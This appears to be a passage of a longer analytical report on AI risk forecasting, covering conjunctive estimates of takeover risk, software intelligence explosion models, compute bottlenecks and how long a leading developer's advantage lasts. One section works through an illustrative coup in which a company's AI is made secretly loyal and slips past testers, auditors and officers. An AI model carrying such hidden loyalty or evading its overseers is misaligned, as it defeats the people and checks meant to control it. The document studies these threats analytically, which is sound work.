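Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, raised roughly this worry in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that the format had influenced it more than the facts had.

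His explanation was that stages share causes. If the first two steps on a list happen and both are surprising, some underlying force has probably driven both, and the same force makes the remaining steps likely. The later conditional probabilities should therefore be so high that splitting the claim into more stages hardly lowers the overall probability.

Soares tested himself on both versions. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he gave quick answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Using more stages lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against the effect, and he took this as a sign that his conditional probabilities were still too low.

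The same test shows that the format can explain little of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. The format lowered Soares's estimate by eight points, but his 77% was 72 points above Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap came from their different views about AI. On the three-premise list, Soares gave a 95% chance that safe systems would be difficult to build, compared with Carlsmith's 35%, and a 95% chance that unsafe systems would then cause a catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 20%. Soares also said that such a large gap implied a disagreement about substance.

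Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive. His example was the prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Forecasters need judgement to find an argument's real divisions. He thought that when one underlying factor links several premises, a good argument should make that factor a premise. In Silver's case, the factor might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster could estimate how likely that was, then estimate the chance of nomination if it was true and if it wasn't.

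For AI takeover, the possible common factors Carlsmith suggested included a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. The last would link the premises only through the forecaster's beliefs. Carlsmith also said he had been considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had allowed. He was less concerned about routes to takeover that his premises left out, and doubted that they accounted for more than half of the total risk.

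They also disagreed about which side of the question to divide into stages. Carlsmith had restated his argument positively, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, and this version gives a 95% chance of safety. Soares answered that middling probabilities produce a high total in such a list, just as they produce a low total in a conjunctive one, so the restatement was no check on the original argument. He proposed a conjunctive argument for survival instead, in which humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that survival has a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends on whether survival needs all three, and that it might happen without one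 of them, which is much like Yudkowsky's point about alternative routes.

Soares later developed this view into his disjunctive model. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argued that to avoid it, humanity would need a workable strategy for deploying the technology, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations able to handle deployment safely.

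A disjunctive model of ruin is also a conjunctive model of survival, because survival requires avoiding every path to ruin. The same mistakes therefore bias its risk estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose, for illustration, that survival needs three things, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of ruin is 87.5%. But a competent society would be more likely to manage all three. If each has an 80% chance in a competent world and a 20% chance in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival rises to 26%. Updating too little on earlier steps makes risk estimates like Carlsmith's too low and those like Soares's too high.

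Disjunctive claims also need a check that each item would be enough on its own. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it has many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would suffice. If speed mattered only in combination with several of the other advantages, the claim would be partly conjunctive and less secure than the length of the list suggests.

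### Checking a staged estimate of power concentration

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that an AI company executive seizes a country through secretly loyal AI. She lists six stages, with probabilities invented here for illustration: his company gains a large lead (20%), it automates its AI research (50%), he makes its AI secretly loyal to him (10%), testers miss the loyalty (50%), the armed forces adopt the AI (40%), and the coup succeeds (50%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1%.

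She should first check whether each stage is required. A large lead would help the executive, but he could succeed without one. If she drops that stage and her other figures are the same with or without a lead, the total rises to 0.5%. That total still covers only one route to power, and the other routes need their own estimates.

She then has to check that each probability assumes the earlier stages have happened. Her 50% for testers missing the loyalty may come from thinking about companies where human engineers read the code. If AI has already taken over much of their work, as the earlier stages imply, she might raise the figure to 80%. She might instead lower it to 30% if automating research led the government to put inspectors inside the company. Conditioning on earlier stages raises a probability only when the stages are positively correlated, although the fallacy's critics usually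 expect an increase.

The hardest part is working out what she would learn if the earlier stages had happened. She can imagine reading in the news that a leading company's models have carried a hidden loyalty for two years without anyone noticing. She would probably then have less confidence in the military's own checks and in the government's ability to stop a coup. If she raised the last two figures to 60% and 70%, and kept 80% for the testers, the total would be 1.7%, 17 times her original answer. She needs a reason for every change, because a forecaster who raises numbers only to avoid the fallacy can reach any total she likes.

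She can also check her estimate by following Soares's advice and listing what could stop the coup. Company auditors, military testers and officers who refuse to take part might each be enough. If, for illustration, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail 12.5% of the time. But if the auditors and testers rely on the same AI tools to inspect the systems, and those systems have already replaced the officers who might have refused, the chance that all three fail could be close to 50%.

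## Software-only intelligence explosion as a common cause of fast takeoff

How strongly a software-only intelligence explosion is linked to a fast takeoff depends on the probability of a fast takeoff if an explosion happens and the probability of one if it doesn't. The first probability depends largely on how strongly AI progress accelerates further AI progress.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fizzles

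Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the researchers need 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

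Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, though slowing progress can still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

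Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing software improvements with growth in the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on the research institute Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures make acceleration plausible, but the computer vision range extends below 1.

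### Simulating the explosion with computing power fixed

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this idea into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when AI has just taken over all the research at an AI company. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, and every system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The results are therefore conditional on full automation and no human delays, so a forecaster has to multiply them by the probability that both conditions hold.

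Each doubling of software supplies twice as much research labour, which helps to produce the next doubling. The time between doublings changes by this rule:

Next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The new quantity, p, measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, or about 1.23 at the median p of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden draw all four inputs at random from ranges.

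| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, the exponent is −0.05 and the next doubling takes about 3% less time. With p unchanged, it takes about 11% less time if r is 2.4 and 15% more if r is 0.6.

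These percentages apply only at the start, because software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so it reaches zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit (a little under two factors of ten in the median case), while an r that starts at 2.4 stays above 1 for 58% of the distance. High returns therefore make progress accelerate faster and for longer.

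The median for r involves a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with the 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. They raise the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines that open up new easy gains, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before full automation arrives. The doubling is a compromise between toy experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If they had used 1.7, their median would have been about 1.0, the boundary between acceleration and fizzling.

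The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to automate research will learn 100 to a million times less efficiently than a person does over a lifetime, and that human learning is itself 10,000 to 10 billion times less efficient than the best possible. They call this input a massive remaining uncertainty.

### What drives the results

In 57% of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, measured at the recent overall rate, and in 18% it makes at least ten. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The figures are nearly the same in a variant where the company uses some of its software gains to shorten its training runs. Davidson and Houlden warn that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously.

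The table shows how much of this comes from acceleration and how much from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and computing power the other half, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. To fit that into one year, software has to improve at an average of 6 times its recent pace. The table compares the share of runs in which the initial speed-up is already that large with the share that reach the target in the full simulation. The middle two columns are calculations from the published ranges.

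| Progress | Average pace needed | Initial speed-up is enough | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the initial speed-up alone gives almost the same results as the whole model, because progress accelerates in some runs and slows down in others, and the two effects roughly cancel. Much of the 57% reflects a guess about the speed-up on the first day, so it does not measure how likely AI progress is to be self-reinforcing.

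Acceleration matters far more over four months. No run starts at more than 32 times the recent pace, so every run that makes ten years of progress in four months must have accelerated. Those runs are 12% of the total, and two thirds of the runs that make ten years of progress in a year.

The same ranges give rough conditional probabilities. Progress accelerates at first in about 58% of runs. About 21% of those runs fit ten years of progress into four months, and none of the others do. At least 55% of the runs that accelerate fit three years of progress into four months, compared with at most 21% of the rest. An explosion and a fast takeoff are therefore strongly linked if "fast" means a few months, but the published results don't show how strong the link is if it means a year.

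### Dependence between the inputs

Davidson and Houlden draw their inputs independently, and they answer one objection to this in an appendix. Both r and p depend on how much extra labour speeds up research, but r = p/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. One could object that they should have drawn p and β independently, since β is more fundamental than r. A high p would then usually come with a high r.

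They reply that the best evidence is about r. If past data show that r is 2, someone who decides that p is high should conclude that β is high as well. So drawing r and p independently makes p and β rise and fall together. For instance, if r is 1.2, a p of 0.3 implies a β of 0.25, and a p of 0.6 implies a β of 0.5.

The objector's method would give a higher chance of ten years of progress in one year, because linking high values of p to high values of r would make the combination that speeds up progress most more common. When r is 3.6, for example, each early doubling takes 7% less time than the one before if p is 0.15, and 26% less if p is 0.6.

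The appendix does not address a link between the initial speed-up and r, but Davidson and Houlden's caveats include a reason to expect one. If fully automated research would be 30 times faster, weaker AI may already have made research 10 times faster and used up the easy improvements. By the time full automation arrived, returns would then be lower and the limits closer. A high initial speed-up would therefore tend to come with a low r, which would shrink the ten-year tail, because most runs in that tail depend on both being high. Davidson and Houlden accept that their main simulation overestimates the size of the explosion for this reason.

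There is also a link in the opposite direction, because in the paper's formulas both the initial speed-up and r depend on how much of software progress comes from thinking and how much from running experiments. At the median assumption of 50% from thinking, the initial speed-up is 15. With the other values unchanged, a 30% share gives a speed-up of 5 and an r of 0.7, while a 70% share gives a speed-up of 45 and an r of 1.7. Nobody knows the true share, so a forecaster who learned that the initial speed-up was large should also expect better returns afterwards (a higher r).

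This link would enlarge the ten-year tail, and it isn't clear whether it is stronger or weaker than the loss of easy gains.

One variant of the simulation comes close to testing the loss of easy gains. In this "gradual boost" version, AI assistance starts by adding 10% to the pace of software progress and grows over five years to the full speed-up, so some of the easy improvements are used up before AI assistance reaches full strength. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years rises to 32%. Because this version starts at an earlier date, Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away, and they think these changes probably explain the higher figure. The rise therefore doesn't show that using up easy gains is harmless, but it does show that the chance of ten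 years of progress is much more sensitive to r and the limits than the chance of three years is.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They point out that, among the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments have been important, though it can't show whether more thinking could replace them.

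The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, adding labour can always raise output, even if the amount of capital is fixed. Below 1, fixed capital limits output no matter how much labour is added. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argue that a similar figure for AI research would make a software-only explosion stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so their simulation has no such limit.

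Davidson had already answered this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He converts the elasticity σ into a parameter ρ = 1 − 1/σ, which is zero when σ is 1 and negative when σ is below 1. If labour and computing power have equal weight and the supply of chips is fixed, the fastest possible pace, as a multiple of today's, is:

Maximum pace = 2^(−1/ρ)

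The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum pace of about 6 times today's. At −0.2 the maximum is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times. Davidson finds a maximum of 6 implausible because it would apply even if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could surely run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and choose better ideas. He also notes that the economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster.

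A sceptic could say that software progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which better algorithms don't increase because the largest runs grow too. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress hasn't slowed down. This is his best argument because it rests on historical evidence. His argument about the maximum pace rests mostly on intuition and conversations with researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

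Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of chips would have little effect early on but might stop the explosion after several tenfold improvements. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that training efficiency effectively improves at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He concedes that ρ = 0, the assumption in his report with Eth, was probably a bit too high.

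Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They used data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought much more computing power per employee. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking easily replaces computing power. Whitfill and Wu also made a second estimate, which counts experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves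 nothing without more experiments.

We can't tell from the evidence which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill later called for companies to run trials with randomly assigned compute budgets. By their rough calculation, r falls below 1 once compute accounts for two thirds of research input, even without a hard ceiling.

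This disagreement affects several of the model's inputs at once. If the maximum pace is 6 times today's, an initial speed-up of 8 is impossible, later acceleration is negligible, and three years of progress in one year is just out of reach without more chips. If there is no maximum, the large initial speed-up, substantial later acceleration, and three years of progress in one year all become possible together. As an illustration, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to a hard maximum of 6, and otherwise trusts Davidson and Houlden, should halve both of their headline figures, to about 28% and 9%. The resulting forecast averages a scenario with a good chance of a very fast takeoff and one with almost none.

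### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research work for economists to compare the loop with real data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or chips. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points, and that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, because a 0.065-point gain would then add about 1% to research effort, enough to produce the next 1% improvement in algorithms.

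Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Anthropic's first coding agent. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and an engineer's productivity is only one part of research effort, so the true figure may be well below 9%.

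But 9% is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. The threshold is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues base the return to research effort on growth rates measured mostly before AI did much of the work. If the return were 1.7 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 9%. Their calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the next year.

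Other measures suggest that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures shows how much faster algorithms are improving, because engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and the OpenAI figure measures computing use rather than research results.

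The pace of AI progress alone can't establish whether an intelligence explosion is under way. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher research productivity can speed up progress without making the loop of AI improving AI self-amplifying, and the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies share their improvements, the field as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no single company is, so an explosion would not necessarily give any one company a lead.

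The newest theoretical work, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two effects of better software: existing AI does more research per chip, and AI takes over tasks that only humans could do before. Its model does not cover shortages of computing power for training or experiments, so it does not settle the dispute about computing power.

An intelligence explosion could also happen without a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills, such as optimising code, than in broad abilities. AI might become extremely good at making training more efficient while improving slowly at strategy or persuasion, where success is harder to check. They also expect growth spurts that stall. For example, if training consists of two processes that use equal computing power and AI can improve only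 one of them, overall efficiency would only double even if AI cut the computing power that process needs to zero.

### Fast takeoff without a software-only explosion

A one-off boost from automation could be enough to cause a fast takeoff. In 60% of Davidson and Houlden's runs, the initial speed-up would produce at least three years of progress in one year if the pace held steady, but the pace falls when r is below 1. With r at 0.6 and p at 0.3, even an initial speed-up of 32 gives slightly less than three years of progress in the first year. A one-off boost is therefore likely to cause a fast takeoff mainly when it is large and returns are only just too low for acceleration.

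AI progress could also accelerate through better chips and more chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that, setting aside regulation and conflict, progress would accelerate after full automation with a probability of about 50% from software alone, 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. These estimates imply that if software alone is not enough, there is still an 80% chance that progress eventually accelerates when AI also improves chip technology and builds chips with robots.

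But the hardware loops are slower. Training a new model takes about three months. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes around a year. Building new factories takes years. They expect an explosion driven by software to be the most sudden, followed by one that depends on better chips, then one that depends on new factories. AI might shorten these delays, but much of the acceleration from hardware would probably still come too late for a one-year deadline.

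Erdil and Barnett describe an even more gradual path, in which AI takes over ordinary jobs across the economy before it can fully automate research. Economic growth could eventually reach perhaps ten times today's rate, but only after several disruptive waves of automation that everyone would notice. If they are right, a fast takeoff is unlikely with or without a software-only explosion.

All of this suggests that a fast takeoff is much less likely without a software-only explosion than with one, though far from impossible. How much less likely matters for the other risk factors too. Suppose an explosion, E, makes both a fast takeoff, F, and secrecy, S, more likely, and the two are otherwise unconnected. The amount by which their joint probability exceeds the product of their marginal probabilities is:

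P(E) × (1 − P(E)) × [P(F|E) − P(F|not E)] × [P(S|E) − P(S|not E)]

A software-only intelligence explosion creates no correlation between fast takeoff and secrecy if it leaves the probability of either one unchanged. As an invented example, suppose an explosion has a 30% chance of happening, and raises the chance of secrecy from 20% to 40% and the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 60%. If the two are otherwise independent, they occur together 8.6% of the time. An estimate that treats them as fully independent gives 6.5%, which is about a quarter too low. If a fast takeoff already has a 40% chance without an explosion, they occur together 12.8% of the time, and the same estimate gives 12.0%, which is only slightly too low.

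## Whether faster progress widens the leader's advantage

Whether a fast takeoff makes a large capability lead more likely depends on how quickly rivals catch up. In the simplest case, a follower makes the same progress as the leader, but a fixed time later. The capability gap is then the progress the leader made during that delay, so faster progress widens it.

Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, gives a way to measure this. Doubling the number of chips doubles it, and so does doubling the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate:

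Gap = 10^(pace × delay)

If a follower is four months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.2 at the recent pace of progress, 10 at three times that pace, and about 2,150 at ten times that pace. Davidson and colleagues treat a thousandfold increase as roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship holds, a four-month delay puts the follower about a ninth of such a step behind at the recent pace, and slightly more than a whole step behind at ten times that pace.

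But speed doesn't change how long the leader is the only one with a particular ability. If the leader's AI learns to break into an army's control systems in March, the follower's AI, which is four months behind, learns to do it in July, however fast both are improving. A faster pace gives the leader a larger advantage during those four months.

Whether a fast takeoff makes a large lead more likely therefore depends on how the lead is measured. This calculation gives no reason to think a one-year lead is more likely in a fast takeoff, but it does give reason to think a thousandfold gap in effective compute is. With a four-month delay, that gap requires three years of progress in four months, which happened in 41% of the runs in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

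### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Confusion between these units undermined a well-known argument by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He used "soft takeoff" to mean a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project would still be able to dominate the rest, whether or not it chose to, though many people thought a soft takeoff would prevent this.

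He argued from military history that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive if any state had had one. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

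The leading project would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo pointed out that it could pull away without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret. He expected leaks and spying to continue at close to their present rate, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

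In his illustrative scenario, the lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This estimate looks too high. At 10 to 100 times the pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below the 30 years he considered sufficient.

Kokotajlo described the more serious problem in his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. As an invented example, suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If the follower starts to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months behind, and the leader would need to hoard 3,000 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that when the leader produces only a small part of general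 progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot. The wind represents research that everyone can use.

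To add sharing to the formula, suppose the follower can use the public part of the leader's progress immediately and reproduces the private part after a fixed delay. The exponent is then private share × pace × delay. The table gives the gap in effective compute for a four-month delay.

| Share of the leader's progress that is private | Recent pace | 3 times the pace | 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
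| 100% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 30% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |

A leader that progresses at ten times the recent pace but shares 90% of its progress is no further ahead than one that progresses at the recent pace and shares nothing. In this model, an explosion would widen the gap far more if it also made research more private. It might well do so, because a company's own AI systems would make discoveries that the company now takes from published work. In his review, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The tenfold gap in the middle row doesn't look decisive, so his view seems to require either that the company's share grows or that a modest gap is enough.

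A modest gap could be enough for a company that didn't have to fight. Kokotajlo notes that small groups often gain control of large organisations, and imagines a company using lobbying and activism, backed by its technology, to take over the American government. He also still holds that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that leads of a few months to three years are common. The review therefore weakens the case that a lead would last, but not the rest of his argument.

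### How followers catch up

Even private discoveries may take less than four months to reproduce. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how the model improved when it used more computing power to answer, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI model can also train their own on its output, and rivals can take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

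Kokotajlo's expectation that leaks will stay slow is reasonable as long as people do the copying. But a follower with its own capable AI could use it to study the leader's products, and copying is usually easier than inventing. On the other hand, once AI does the leader's research, fewer employees will know anything worth stealing. In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader but was unsure whether they could outweigh the automatic shrinking of its lead.

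Followers may also progress faster than the leader once their own software explosions begin. According to Davidson and colleagues, whoever has the most chips and the best initial algorithms can run the fastest software explosion, but one company might have the most chips and another the best algorithms. Suppose the company with the best algorithms begins an explosion at five times the recent pace of progress. Four months later, a rival with far more chips reaches the same starting point and progresses at ten times the recent pace. The first company's lead peaks at about 46 times the rival's effective compute, and the rival overtakes it eight months after the first explosion began.

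Physical limits eventually close a gap too, because a leader that reaches them has to stop while its followers can continue. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. They also think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double about once a day, roughly 100 times the recent pace. At that speed, the leader would reach the limits in about six weeks. A follower four months behind would not yet have started, so the gap would be the full 12 orders of magnitude. If the follower then improved at the same speed, it would catch up within about six weeks of starting, unless the leader had found a way to stop it.

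### How long the window stays open

A very large gap can thus still close too soon for the leader to use it. In the scenario Davidson and colleagues call bumpy, a software explosion slows after about a 1,000-fold improvement. Suppose two companies are four months apart, and each makes that improvement at ten times the recent pace and otherwise improves at the recent pace. The leader's burst lasts 3.6 months and ends just before the follower's begins. The gap peaks at a little over 1,000-fold, stays above 100-fold for about three months, and is back to 2.2-fold within eight months of the start of the leader's burst.

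Those three months might be enough for a plotter to hack autonomous weapons that an army already has, but probably not to build factories and a robot army in secret. He would also have to realise in time that his lead was decisive, which is hard if he can't see what his rivals have. Kokotajlo stresses that a project with a decisive strategic advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail.

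A lead can also help to prolong itself, because a project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, as Kokotajlo notes. Something similar applies to countries. Forethought considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, using this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, and k is the same for every country. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output. The larger country's output would become infinite on some date, though no real economy could have infinite output. Halfway to that date, the larger country has 67% of world output, and nine tenths of the way there, it has 86%. This is the fixed-delay case again, because both countries follow the same curve and the smaller one stays a constant time behind.

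Forethought sees two main difficulties for a country that wants to outgrow all the others in this way. Countries that trade grow together, so the country would need more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign factories, and the US government would have to block many of these sales even though they would make the country richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

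A small group that had already seized the government might make that effort, since obedient AI could help it run the state and block trade. The coup would then come before the lasting lead and help cause it. A forecaster who assumes a lasting lead must precede a coup would leave this case out.

### Who controls each type of explosion

Catching up is also easier if the leader has to rely on other companies. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by the inputs they need. In a software explosion, the owners of the existing AI chips and the best algorithms have control. This would probably happen first in the United States, which has most of the chips and most of the leading developers. If it went far enough, power could become concentrated in one country or even one company.

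Davidson and colleagues describe an AI-technology explosion, in which progress also depends on better chips. The company with the best AI would then need chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These suppliers could demand a share of the gains or sell to a rival. A full-stack explosion, in which AI and robots also build more chips, would require mines, power stations and construction as well. Davidson and colleagues expect power to be most widely spread in this case, with larger roles for countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

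Power can be spread across countries and still be concentrated within them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a full-stack explosion might generally favour authoritarian countries over democracies. A ruler who controlled his country's mines, factories and robots could become much stronger at home even if no country was far ahead of the others.

A fast takeoff is most likely to create a large lead when software alone drives it, but that lead might not last into the later phases. In the bumpy scenario, the leader's software progress slows and further growth must wait for new chips or new factories. A follower four months behind in software can catch up during that wait. Davidson and colleagues also describe a rapid scenario, in which software improves at least a millionfold within months and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips. Chip progress then takes off before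 software progress has noticeably slowed, so followers get no pause in which to catch up.

### What has happened to leads since 2023

AI progress has already accelerated once, so the question can be roughly tested. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It estimates that this score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

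Individual models now lead for much less time than they used to. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 successive models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

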